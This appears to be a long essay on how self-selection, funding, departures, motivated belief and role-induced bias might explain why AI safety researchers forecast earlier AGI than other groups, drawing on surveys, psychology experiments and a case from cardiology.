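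Timing did affect how much Tallinn gave. His donations grew from 2017 because he thought it very possible that the human economy would not survive human-level AI, and he saw no point in still having a fortune when money became worthless.

Tallinn gave seed money to smart people who were "aligned", meaning roughly that they shared the aim of reducing existential risk, and gave them more if they became productive. This favours people who agree with the aim, but Tallinn also tried to fund a variety of approaches and gave some credence to any argument with no known flaw.

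By 2025 Tallinn was relying on other people's judgement. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve people evaluated that year's grants, and names nine, including Labenz and Nate Soares, the MIRI president who has stopped saving for retirement. Separate tracks for fairness and freedom had their own evaluators, which widened the range of interests. The grant-listing site Granted AI reproduces the fund's explanation that donors' priorities guide the evaluators, who may support other work and sometimes do. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, who had sometimes served as an evaluator, described the evaluators as people who had been in the community for a while, so they had already been through selection themselves.

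Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, has been more explicit about dates. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he said he was stepping down as chief executive of the software company Asana in large part because of exhaustion, and in part because of his philanthropy, which began in 2012 and had grown to include AI safety and pandemic risk. He described himself as "pretty much a short timelines person", regarded these risks as present problems and wanted to concentrate on them. That explains why he gave them more attention in 2025, but it does not show whether he had short timelines before his first AI safety grant.

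Donors' timelines change who gets funded only if donors favour people who agree with them. In an invented example, 20% of wealthy people expect AGI by 2035 and are three times as likely as the others to fund safety, so they make up 43% of the field's donors. If half of all applicants also expect AGI by 2035 and donors ignore this, half of the grantees will too. If the donors with short timelines instead favour applicants who agree with them by two to one, and all donors give equal amounts, the share of grantees who expect AGI by 2035 rises to 57%. If those donors also give ten times as much as the others, it rises to 65%. With only a few very large donors, the preferences of one or two people could matter a good deal.

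More large donors may soon come from Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public. Many employees will also become millionaires, though they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody yet knows what they will support, but *From Carnegie to Claude* (AFP, 2026) reports that many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and favours AI safety among other causes. If they do fund safety, some of the field's donors will be people Anthropic chose to hire.

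### People who leave

Selection continues after people enter the field. If people with longer timelines leave more often, the average timeline among those who remain gets shorter even if nobody changes their mind.

In 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks and forecasts AI progress, to found Mechanize. Fortune reported that the company aims to "enable the full automation of the economy". Besiroglu and Erdil expected AGI in about 2045 or later, much later than most people at the Summit did.

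Their timelines may not have been the reason they left. Fortune called Besiroglu's motive unclear, but noted that Mechanize put the market for automating work at $60 trillion a year, based on wages worldwide. Besiroglu and Erdil also doubted that an intelligence explosion was plausible, rejected the usual way of thinking about alignment and expected automation to make the economy double every year or two. People with those views see less to fear from AI and more to gain from building it. They may also tend to have longer timelines, in which case people leaving because of those views would shorten the average timeline of those who stayed.

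A few departures affect a mean much more than a median. In a team of ten where seven people name 2033 and three name 2050, the mean is 2038 and the median is 2033. If those three leave, the mean falls to 2033 and the median stays the same. Losses on this scale would therefore have little effect on the Summit's median, although steady losses over many years could have a larger one. Some people also leave a team but stay in the field. Farquhar and Shah report that many former members of their team now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

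It is debatable whether the three had belonged to the safety field. Epoch had received money from safety funders and advertised for donations and staff among people worried about AI risk, so some of those people felt betrayed. Others had always thought of it as a neutral research group. Its director said the staff held a range of views, and that learning more about AI had made the director more sceptical of the risks.

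Some in the safety community concluded that forecasting organisations should vet recruits more carefully. An Epoch employee replied that this would create an intellectual bubble, and another critic pointed out that forecasts from an organisation that hired only people with short timelines would merely reflect its hiring policy. One proposed compromise was to hire people with any timeline if they agreed not to speed up AI development later. This would still indirectly favour people with short timelines if those who expect AGI late are less willing to agree.

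The call for more vetting included a prediction that Epoch would find it harder to raise money. That did not happen with at least one funder, Coefficient Giving, whose grantmakers recommended $68 million for Epoch over three years, more than twice what it had given Epoch over the previous four years.

### Invitations, surveys and public predictions

Soon after the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security published their survey results, one critic argued that they had invited people partly for sharing the outlook of a few hubs of the effective altruism and AI safety communities. According to the critic, the organisers then asked the invitees to read memos by central figures with that outlook, polled them, and presented the results as agreement among the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

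An organiser accepted the description of the invitees as fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the critic had exaggerated the influence of the reading. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and some that the organisers had initially recommended received fewer votes. Many people had probably also answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, although the organiser lacked complete data on this. The argument about memos mainly concerned which risks deserve more resources, so it has little bearing on the median of 2033, for which the invitations matter more.

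Another critic replied that plenty of people worry about existential risk without sharing that outlook, including those at MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and some machine learning academics. Inviting more of these academics would probably have made the median later, judging by surveys of AI researchers, while inviting more people who think like Soares might have made it earlier.

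Some people select themselves out before an organiser decides whom to invite. People who think AGI is far off but worry about the harms of present-day AI often describe their work as AI ethics, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

Selection also affects which predictions become public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates get more publicity. People are more inclined to announce a belief they think others do not hold, which favours both very early and very late dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers may prefer more alarming books.

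The way researchers collect predictions can add to this. If ten people write books about life in 2050 and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others may not, so a researcher who reads all ten books may find only early predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in conversation. The MIRI collection recorded a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor.

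AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated very roughly that these biases make the median predicted date less than a decade too early. Surveys are less affected because answering is quick and usually anonymous, and people mostly decide to take part before they see the question about AI. A survey of the safety field would still reflect any selection that had shaped who works in it.

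### Selection in the comparison groups

The groups compared with the safety field are not random samples either. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews the forecasts of five groups and finds a different weakness in each. Leaders of AI companies, for example, are selected for optimism about AI and have a product to promote.

In February 2026, the month of the Summit's survey, forecasters on the site Metaculus put a 50% chance on AGI by 2033, the same year as the Summit's median. Metaculus's definition of AGI has four parts, including general robotic abilities, so the two questions differ. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. If the same interest draws people to both the site and the safety field, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

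Selection for interest in AI may also help explain why two groups of expert forecasters disagree. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median date of 2048 for a 25% chance of AGI. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an exceptional record, put about a 28% chance on AGI by 2030, under the same definition. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety had engaged much more deeply with AI and that its members were selected for interest in the subject. Selection doesn't explain the whole gap of nearly two decades, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety's own dates had been considerably later in 2022.

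General forecasting may also lose people who come to expect AGI soon. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, went on to work on AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress that gave roughly a 25% chance of superhuman AI coders arriving in 2027. If others with short timelines leave general forecasting for AI work, surveys of the remaining forecasters will produce later dates.

This loss matters more in a small group than in the pool of 10,000, which hardly changed when the entrants left. Suppose there are 100 elite forecasters with the same mix of beliefs as that pool, and half of the 20 who expect AGI by 2035 leave for AI work. The share who expect AGI by 2035 then falls from 20% to 11% among the remaining 90, and the group's median moves from 2050 to a later year. Each person who moves makes the safety field's dates earlier and the forecasters' dates later, which widens the gap between them.

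The median forecast of LEAP's superforecasters was slightly earlier than the experts', so there is no obvious sign that many forecasters with short timelines had left. But the median might have been even earlier if everyone who once did general forecasting had stayed.

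## Motivated belief and other ways that a career could change a forecast

Self-selection, screening and departures can give the safety field an early median timeline even if nobody changes their forecast. But some people's timelines have shortened since they joined, and their jobs may be part of the reason. An entry effect is the change in a person's timeline caused by joining the field. Outsiders' forecasts also move, as AI researchers' forecasts did between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so some of the change after joining would have happened anyway.

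### Three explanations for one changed mind

Ines, a hypothetical engineer, expects AGI in 2045 when she starts a job at a safety organisation. Three years later she expects it in 2033. Over the same period, engineers with similar training who stayed out of the field have moved their forecasts from 2045 to 2042. Her forecast moved twelve years and theirs moved three, so her entry effect is nine years. Motivated belief, socialisation or learning on the job could each account for those nine years.

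Motivated belief changes a person's forecast when an early date suits them, rather than because of evidence. Suppose Ines runs a project that will matter only if AGI arrives before about 2040, and she has to persuade funders to renew it every year. Without deciding to, she looks for flaws in new results that suggest AI progress is slowing, but forwards results that suggest it is speeding up to her team. She would bet her own money on her forecast of 2033. Someone who told funders 2033 while privately expecting 2045 would be lying, which is a different problem because their belief has not changed.

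The socialisation explanation is that Ines drifted towards her colleagues' dates. She might have done so through conformity, noticing that 2045 gets odd looks at lunch, saying "around 2040" instead, and after a while believing it. The arguments she hears at work might also have moved her. Her colleagues know every argument for an early date, while the people who could best defend a late one work elsewhere. Each argument she hears may be sound, but most will favour an early date. Brenner et al. reason in *One-sided Evidence* that people who receive consistent evidence from one side may be more confident than people who receive conflicting evidence from both.

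Ines may also have changed her forecast because her job gave her evidence that outsiders did not have. Perhaps she tests AI models before their release and has seen them do tasks she had not expected until the late 2030s. Anthropic's staff, who see AI agents do a large share of the company's work, may have evidence of this kind.

One way to distinguish motivated belief, socialisation and learning from evidence is to ask what would have happened if one circumstance had been different. If Ines's belief was motivated, she would have had no reason to drift towards 2033 if funders had paid equally well for projects that assume AGI in 2060. If socialisation changed her forecast, doing the same work among colleagues who expected AGI in 2050 would have moved it later. If she learned her forecast from test results, an engineer with no stake and no friends in the field should also move towards 2033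 after seeing them.

The categories overlap a little. Suppose a colleague who has seen confidential results tells Ines that AGI will probably arrive by 2033. She can reasonably move her forecast some way towards that date, and if the results justify it, she has learned something. But if ten colleagues rely on the same results and she moves a little further for each of them, she counts the same evidence ten times. Most of that movement is socialisation, even though it began with real evidence.

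### Who gains from an early date

The argument that motivated belief explains the field's timelines needs three premises:

1. Short timelines bring people in the field money, status or a sense of importance.
2. People's beliefs respond to such rewards without their noticing.
3. The response is large enough to matter.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, defended something like the first two in a 2019 essay that called short timelines a scam. Taylor argued that optimistic entrepreneurs raise more money than cautious ones, and that an AI project looks more valuable if AGI is possible soon, so there is economic pressure to exaggerate how soon it could come. Taylor cited the Human Brain Project, among other examples. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and it won a very large grant from the European Union, but many people considered it a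 failure by 2013.

Fear of a rival can raise money too. In 1982 Japan began an ambitious programme to build intelligent computers, and a group of American companies responded by forming a research consortium. The Japanese programme fizzled out ten years later. By then some American computer scientists were saying privately that their colleagues had overstated the threat to win government support. Taylor compared this to the argument that one's own side must build AGI first because others will build it carelessly.

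Taylor also thought that the AI field's treatment of critics protected short timelines. When the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out the limits of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, several researchers told him to propose an alternative or to take the criticism to the field's own conferences. Under that rule, someone who doubts that AGI is near can join the discussion only by offering another route to it. This was probably Taylor's weakest example, because at least two of those researchers, Yann LeCun and Zachary Lipton, were also sceptical that AGI was near. Taylor replied that the rule had this effect whatever they believed, which is possible but hard to check.

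Most of this was about AI companies and researchers, so it does not apply directly to people who work on safety, but they have financial incentives of their own. Shorter timelines are one reason Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants so quickly, and if most experts came to expect AGI in 2080, some of that money would probably go to other causes.

However, individuals are often rewarded for believing that AI is dangerous rather than that AGI is near. In an online argument about who had more reason to deceive themselves, one commenter noted that MIRI pays Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Nate Soares $235,000, and predicted that it would lose its donations if they announced that the risk was very low. Others replied that both could earn similar amounts elsewhere, and that people who build AI stand to gain far more. Yudkowsky mentioned a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, meant partly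 to make it easier for him to change his mind, and said he had already sharply changed MIRI's mission twice without losing his job. None of this has much bearing on forecasts of when AGI will arrive, since MIRI could presumably still raise money, though perhaps less, if its leaders expected AGI in 2045.

A sense of importance depends more directly on the forecast date. Someone working on AI safety who expects AGI in 2033 can believe their work is among the most important in history, while someone who expects it in 2090 is at best doing early work for people not yet born to build on. Unpaid students and volunteers can also get this reward.

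But the same belief is frightening, as it was for Alice Blair, and people do not usually talk themselves into expecting an early death. A sense of importance can shorten people's timelines only if it outweighs their dread, which it may do for some people and not for others.

Outsiders have motives as well. Someone who has just started a long doctorate or is counting on a pension has good reason to hope that AGI is far away. In 2019 many AI researchers also worried about hype. Funding for their field had collapsed during earlier "AI winters" after researchers promised too much, so a late date looked more respectable than an early one.

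### Scott Alexander's objection

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected that somebody could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. It is easy to list pressures towards almost any belief, so such a list is not evidence that the pressures on that side are stronger. Alexander suggested looking for the net direction of the bias, for instance by surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. He also disliked words like "scam" for honest reports of reasoning that might be unconsciously biased.

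Taylor replied that an equally convincing essay for the other side would have required lying. Taylor accepted some pressure existed towards mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, but thought that finding one bias does not cancel another. Courts let each side present its case and do not dismiss a case just because someone could argue the opposite.

The comparison with courts helps Alexander more than Taylor, because a court hears both sides before it reaches a verdict and Taylor had already reached one. Still, Taylor was right that pointing to a second pressure does not make the first any less real. The exchange did not settle how large each pressure was, and neither of them had a measurement.

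Taylor also acknowledged that the essay would have been very different, or not written at all, if the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon had seemed to have merit. Those arguments look much better now than they did in 2019. About six years later, a participant in the original discussion returned to it and admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical importance. This commenter wrote that the people promoting AI, whatever their incentives, had been "directionally correct" that others underrated it.

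That concession shows the danger of inferring from a motive that a forecast is too early. The promoters' beliefs may still have been motivated, since a belief can be both profitable and true. The concession also does not vindicate every early date. Taylor cited a poll in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, a deadline that falls in 2029.

### Experiments that assigned people a side at random

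The claim that people respond to rewards without noticing is easier to test. Lawyers make a good comparison because they have to forecast the outcomes of cases in which they represent one side, and their forecasts lean towards that side. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) points out that lawyers partly choose which side to work for. The lean could therefore come from self-selection, as it could in AI safety, unless the lawyers are assigned to sides at random.

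Spamann used a classroom exercise in which 391 law students played government lawyers, defense lawyers, or judges in a mock Supreme Court argument of a real insider-trading case. Afterwards, they all predicted who would win. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a government win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. The judges fell in between. Most of the students had learned their role less than an hour earlier. A reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

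The best-known experiments of this kind use a dispute over a motorcycle accident. The plaintiff demands $100,000 in damages, and both parties read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before they negotiate, each predicts what a real judge awarded and is rewarded for getting close. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995) varied when people learned which side they were on. One group learned before reading the evidence, and the other learned after reading it and making their predictions, as Autor describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006).

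Pairs who knew their roles from the start were less likely to reach a settlement. The explanation is that they had read the evidence in a self-serving way, and so disagreed about what a judge would do. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a substantially smaller difference in the same direction. They considered the replication a success, even though their Bayesian analysis found it more likely than not that there was no effect on settlement. The original result probably exaggerates the effect.

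*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) later tested a remedy in the same dispute, with 98 business students whose results counted towards their grades. Some students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Among those who made no list, plaintiffs predicted an award that was on average $21,783 higher than their opponents predicted, in a case where the judge had actually awarded only $30,560. Among those who made the list, the difference was $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs without the list.

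Babcock and colleagues describe earlier work in which telling disputants about the bias did not help. The disputants expected the other party to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. A safety researcher who has read about motivated belief may therefore be no better protected than one who has not. Writing down the strongest reasons to expect AGI to arrive late might help more.

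### Debaters and persuasion

Students in a mock lawsuit may not resemble professionals who argue for a living. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied debaters at four international competitions in order to find people with more skill and more at stake. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and had debated for more than two years on average. The organisers assigned each team at random to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up.

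Just before each debate, the researchers asked about facts that would be convenient for one side, and rewarded accuracy with chances to win up to €50. On average, debaters thought a fact convenient for their side was about seven percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. Debaters were also about six points more confident that their side of the motion would win in the other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two sides held the same beliefs about the facts.

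Hearing the opposing arguments for an hour did not close the gaps. After the debate, the gap was about five points in factual beliefs and about eight points in confidence, although debaters could now list more arguments for the other side. Four-fifths of the post-debate effect on factual beliefs remained the next day. There was only weak evidence that people's values moved, as measured by how they divided money between two charities.

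Schwardmann and colleagues found no clear sign that larger rewards for accuracy reduced the effect, even when they raised the prize from €5 to €50. The gap in beliefs about facts was about ten points among less experienced debaters and four among more experienced ones, but experience made no difference to confidence. The adjudicators, who knew debating well, predicted that debaters would lean towards their own side, and overestimated how far.

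Persuasion for money can have a similar effect when nobody is arguing the opposite. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), a summary by Schwardmann and van der Weele, describes their experiment with 688 people, who took an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could soon earn money by persuading others of their ability were about six percentage points more confident. A researcher who has to convince a funder is in a similar position, although the participants' beliefs were about their own performance rather than the world.

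### A bias that may not need a motive

These experiments show that a role can change what people sincerely believe, but not that a reward caused the change. Someone who spends 15 minutes thinking of reasons for one side will have more reasons for that side afterwards, whether or not they want it to be right. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the effect arose partly because debaters collected more arguments for their own side and did not fully allow for having done so.

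Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tested whether the bias persisted after the motive for it was gone. They asked 149 students to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case and to sketch a closing argument. After the role ended, the students predicted how a real court had ruled. They earned €5 for a correct answer and gained nothing by favouring their former side. Former prosecution interns were still 14 percentage points more likely than former defence interns to predict a conviction. The result held in a second experiment with a much larger reward.

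Engel and Glöckner's explanation is that people build a coherent story about the case, interpret everything else in light of it, and play down evidence that conflicts with it. If the same thing happens in AI safety, much of what looks like motivated belief may come from the work itself. Ines spends her days asking what could go wrong if AGI arrives in 2033, so she has a detailed picture of that world and hardly any of 2060. She might have moved to an earlier forecast even if her salary and status did not depend on it.

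If money distorts forecasts, funders could correct for it by paying researchers the same whatever they conclude. If the cause is instead hours of one-sided thinking, changing how researchers are paid would do little, and it would be better to have them regularly work on the case against short timelines.

One of Mechanize's founders, answering a charge of motivated reasoning, said he thought people overestimate how much money influences views about AI and underestimate the influence of social groups. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the debating results are at least consistent with beliefs shifting without a financial motive.

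### How far a role could move a timeline

Motivated belief could be real and still have too small an effect to matter here. Schwardmann and colleagues found gaps in factual belief and confidence that were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the invented pool of 10,000 people, 20% expected AGI by 2035 and the median was 2050. If the dates followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 18 years, and a quarter of that is four or five years.

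That is the distance between people who argue for opposite sides. Schwardmann and colleagues compared debaters with neutral adjudicators and concluded that each side had moved by about the same amount. Most outsiders do not spend their careers arguing for late AGI, so the relevant figure is the distance between one side and a neutral person, about two years. The gap between the Summit's respondents and LEAP's experts was 17 years.

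Laboratory experiments give a larger estimate. The seven that Schwardmann and colleagues could compare had an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations. In the invented pool, that would be more than 15 years, which could cover almost the whole gap. But the experiments differ in design, and some also measured the distance between opposing sides. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect the average is too high, because journals prefer striking results and researchers may pick topics on which people are easily swayed.

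A career also lasts much longer than a debate. Years of work might add up to a larger effect, particularly since debaters change sides from round to round and safety researchers mostly do not. But Spamann's students were no more biased when they had known their role for five days than when they had known it for half an hour. If anything, they were less biased, though only one class had the longer period, so other differences could explain this. Safety researchers also get feedback that debaters don't, because every new model is some evidence about how fast AI is improving.

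The size of the effect also depends on the topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average. The effect on AGI timelines could also be large, since the evidence is ambiguous and nobody can look up the answer. Paid experts seem to be susceptible on other ambiguous questions. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law review article, reports that psychologists who think the prosecution hired them give a defendant a higher risk score than those who think they work for the defence, even when the facts are identical.

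Two years is a reasonable guess for how much a person's role alone shifts their forecast, and ten is not absurd. If the shift is two years, something else has to explain most of why the field's median forecast is so early, but if it is ten, fairly mild self-selection would be enough to explain the rest.

### A student who wanted an important career first

All of this assumes that the reward arrives with the job, but people can want a career before they have one. Suppose a student longs to do something that matters and has only a vague guess that AGI will come around 2055. She reads about several problems, and AI safety appeals to her because so few people work on it, but it would be the most important choice only if AGI were near. She studies the arguments hoping that it is, and they persuade her that AGI will probably arrive by 2035. She takes a safety job two years later, and her forecast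 does not change again.

Someone can come to expect AGI by 2035 partly because of what that belief would let her do, and then join the safety field because she holds it. Motivated belief then explains her forecast, and self-selection explains why a person with that forecast is in the field. Both explanations can apply because motives can influence a belief before a person starts the job.

The student resembles the people in the 1995 experiment who knew their side before they read the evidence. Settling on a date before asking what it meant for her career would have been better for her accuracy. But few people study AGI timelines without thinking about what they would do about the answer, and career advice presents the forecast and the opportunity together.

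Motivated belief could account for many of the short timelines in the field even if it changed few people's forecasts. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 people in the invented pool badly want important work. At first 200 of them expect AGI by 2035, the same 20% as in the rest of the pool. Wishful reading then persuades another 200, and a quarter of the resulting 400 enter the field. Half of these 100 entrants owe their short timelines to a motive. In the whole pool, the share who expect AGI by 2035 has risen only from 20% to 22%, which most surveys would miss.

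Suppose motivated reasoning shortened some people's AI timelines before they took jobs in the safety field, and their forecasts then stayed the same. A study that began on their first day at work would find no change in their forecasts. That would be evidence that the job had no effect, but not that their beliefs were unmotivated.

It is hard to say how common such students are. A student who wants to matter could equally become convinced that pandemics or nuclear war, rather than AI, were the most urgent problem. Someone who would rather be a novelist has a motive to conclude that AGI is far away, or that other people are handling it. Such motives could lengthen the timelines of people who stay out of the field, which would also widen the gap between their forecasts and those of people in it.

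### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different changes in a person's timeline over a career, compared with similar people who never entered the field. Self-selection and screening both predict that the person will have a short timeline on the first day and that entering the field will not change it afterwards. Motivated belief that begins with the job should follow the person's stake in a short timeline, so it should grow when they found an organisation, but not simply because another year has passed.

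Socialisation makes the most distinctive prediction, because it should move people's forecasts towards their colleagues' from both directions. A recruit who expects AGI in 2028 and joins a team that expects it in 2035 should adopt a later forecast. Learning can also make forecasts later, if people's work shows them that AI is worse than outsiders think, but it should persuade recruits with early and late forecasts alike, and do so when new evidence arrives.

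Departures from the field are harder to interpret. If a motive sustained the belief, the belief should weaken once the motive is gone, but Engel and Glöckner's students stayed biased after their role had ended. The students made their predictions right after the role, however, and Engel and Glöckner cite other research in which such distortions faded with time, so any bias in a former safety researcher's forecast might take months or years to disappear. Some people also leave *because* their timelines have lengthened, and it would be a mistake to count that change as a result of leaving.

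| Explanation | Before entry | After entry | With years of service | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection or screening | Already earlier than similar people's | No extra change | No extra change in individuals | Stays early |
| Motivated belief formed before entry | Moves earlier as the person comes to want the career | Little or no extra change | Little extra change unless the stake grows | May drift later if the person gives up the ambition |
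| Motivated belief formed after entry | Same as similar people's | Moves earlier once an early date pays | Follows the person's stake, not time served | Drifts later, perhaps slowly |
| Socialisation | Same as similar people's | Moves towards colleagues' dates, from either side | Levels off near the group's view | Drifts towards the views of new colleagues |
| Learning on the job | Same as similar people's | Moves when new evidence arrives, in either direction | Keeps changing while the work supplies fresh evidence | Stays put, and outsiders catch up if the evidence becomes public |

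## Whether forecasts from a self-selected group can be trusted

Self-selection can skew the safety field's median forecast even without motivated belief. If people first concluded that advanced AI would arrive early and then took jobs that suited that view, the jobs did not bias their reasoning. But the field's median could still be a decade off, even if every member was careful and honest, because people who expected later dates were less likely to join.

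### Two histories behind the same gap

Suppose informed people's estimates of when AGI will arrive centre on 2050, while the estimates of those who enter the safety field centre on 2038.

In one possible history, everyone has much the same evidence and reads it with some error. One person gives a little too much weight to an impressive demonstration, another to a failed one. These errors cancel out across the whole group, so its average forecast of 2050 is right. But the people whose errors happened to make their forecasts too early found safety work more urgent, so more of them entered the field. The average forecast among those who entered is 12 years too early, even though they reasoned as well as the people who stayed out.

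Fairly mild selection is enough for this. Let the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 years, about the spread in the invented pool of 10,000. If the chance of entering rises by 3.7% for each year earlier that a person expects AGI, or about 45% per decade, the entrants' average comes out at 2038. (For a bell curve, the shift is the variance times the yearly rate, and 18² × 0.037 is about 12.)

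Surveying more people would not reveal the problem. The average forecast of 100 entrants would typically fall within two years of 2038, and the average of 1,000 within about seven months. A larger sample would make the average look more reliable, but it would still be off by 12 years.

In the other scenario, the entrants saw good evidence before other informed people did. They may have tried an unreleased model or understood a technical result that few people noticed, and anyone else who saw the same evidence would also have changed their forecast to 2038. In that case, 2038 is the best estimate available, and the 12-year gap exists because the other informed people haven't seen the evidence yet.

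An outsider cannot tell from the selection alone which history is real. In both, people expected AGI in 2038 before they entered the field and still did afterwards. Someone who gives the two histories equal odds would put AGI at about 2044. The truth could also be a mixture, with some of the 12 years due to evidence and the rest to luck.

Members of the field have the same problem. An entrant who learns that other informed people's forecasts centre on 2050 can reasonably keep a forecast of 2038 only with a reason to think the others are missing something. Most entrants probably believe they have such a reason, but they would believe this whether or not the others were missing something.

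### The heart drugs

Medicine has a well-documented case of selection misleading a whole field. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how cardiologists in the late 1970s disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed that the drugs might prevent heart attacks, but warned that they could also make the heartbeat worse. His colleagues judged the drugs by whether patients died, while other researchers, such as Joel Morganroth, checked whether the irregular beats became rarer. Morganroth's test took days or weeks instead of years, and it made the drugs look good.

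Drug companies funded the second group, which used the money to publish a great deal. Its members went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. Their measure gradually became the default, even among cardiologists who took no money from industry. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

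Morganroth had recommended the same methods before working with the companies. Holman and Bruner point out that industry-funded researchers could honestly say that the money had not given them their views. The companies had picked them because of those views. Although the field was wrong, a study that tracked each cardiologist's views before and after the first grant might have found no change.

Holman and Bruner also built a simulation to rule out the possibility that money had unconsciously influenced anyone. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 45%. They update their beliefs correctly on their own results and those of their contacts, but their methods differ, and some methods make the worse treatment look better than it is. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the worse treatment's success rate by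 more than three percentage points. Those researchers then supply more of the evidence that everyone else sees and train more of the newcomers, who copy their methods. The more the company paid, the less often the community settled on the better treatment.

When Holman and Bruner added a public funder that backed the most productive researchers, the bias got worse, because the funder often chose researchers whom the company had already made productive. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, changed the simulation so that the company had to learn by trial and error which researchers would produce results it liked. The company could still mislead the community, but a second funder that chose projects at random seemed to counteract the bias.

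Checking each researcher's work would probably not have caught the problem. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto summarise reviews of real drug research, which find that industry-funded studies favour the sponsor's product more often than independent studies do, even though their quality is at least as good by the usual checks.

Funding can skew published forecasts toward early dates even though AI safety funders do not profit from such dates and at least one of them expects many strong applicants to disagree with its outlook. Suppose that one forecaster extrapolates from AI's test scores and gets 2035, while another studies how slowly past technologies spread and gets 2070. If the first finds it somewhat easier to win grants, that forecaster will write more papers and train more students, and in ten years most published forecasts may rely on test scores.

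The comparison is seriously limited because the company in Holman and Bruner's model always preferred the wrong treatment, whereas nobody knows whether short timelines are wrong. If short timelines are right, the same process would help the field reach the truth sooner.

### Which arguments get years of work

Selection also affects which arguments newcomers hear. Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting group, described the problem in a 2023 essay on very high estimates of existential risk from AI, such as 80% by 2070. Sempere wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing the case for taking AGI seriously, and that no community had put the same effort into the case against.

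Sempere quoted a discussion in which Samotsvety's forecasters explained how the field could lose skeptics without anyone suppressing dissent. People who at first think the case is nonsense will usually do something else rather than spend years dissenting within the field. They might include neuroscientists who doubt that larger networks are enough, or engineers who find progress in AI slow. If they were pressed as they left, their reasons would probably sound thin, and people in the field would have good answers ready. The same objections might be much stronger after several years of full-time work.

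So a newcomer can listen fairly to both sides and still hear a lopsided debate. One of the forecasters compared it to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders far outnumber full-time critics, so the defenders have a reply to every common objection and the critics often have not heard the replies.

The economist Philip Trammell has described how the effect builds up over a long argument. Suppose the case for AGI by 2035 has five steps, and each one convinces 80% of the people who hear it, whatever they thought of the others. Of 1,000 listeners, 800 accept the first step and 328 accept all five. The other 672 leave at the first step they reject, no more than 200 of them at any one step. A believer can truthfully tell each of them that 80% of the people who heard that step accepted it, and that most of those who heard the whole case (328 of 410) accepted it. Yet if all 1,000 had stayed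 to the end, about two-thirds would have rejected at least one step.

Debates about true theories can be lopsided too. The Samotsvety discussion mentions the biologists who compiled long lists of answers to creationists. Evolution is true, and few of its critics could match the biologists' knowledge. People who abandon a good argument at its second step may have missed the reply that would have persuaded them. An uneven debate therefore doesn't count against short timelines, but it gives newcomers less reason to be confident when they look at the arguments and conclude that one side clearly won.

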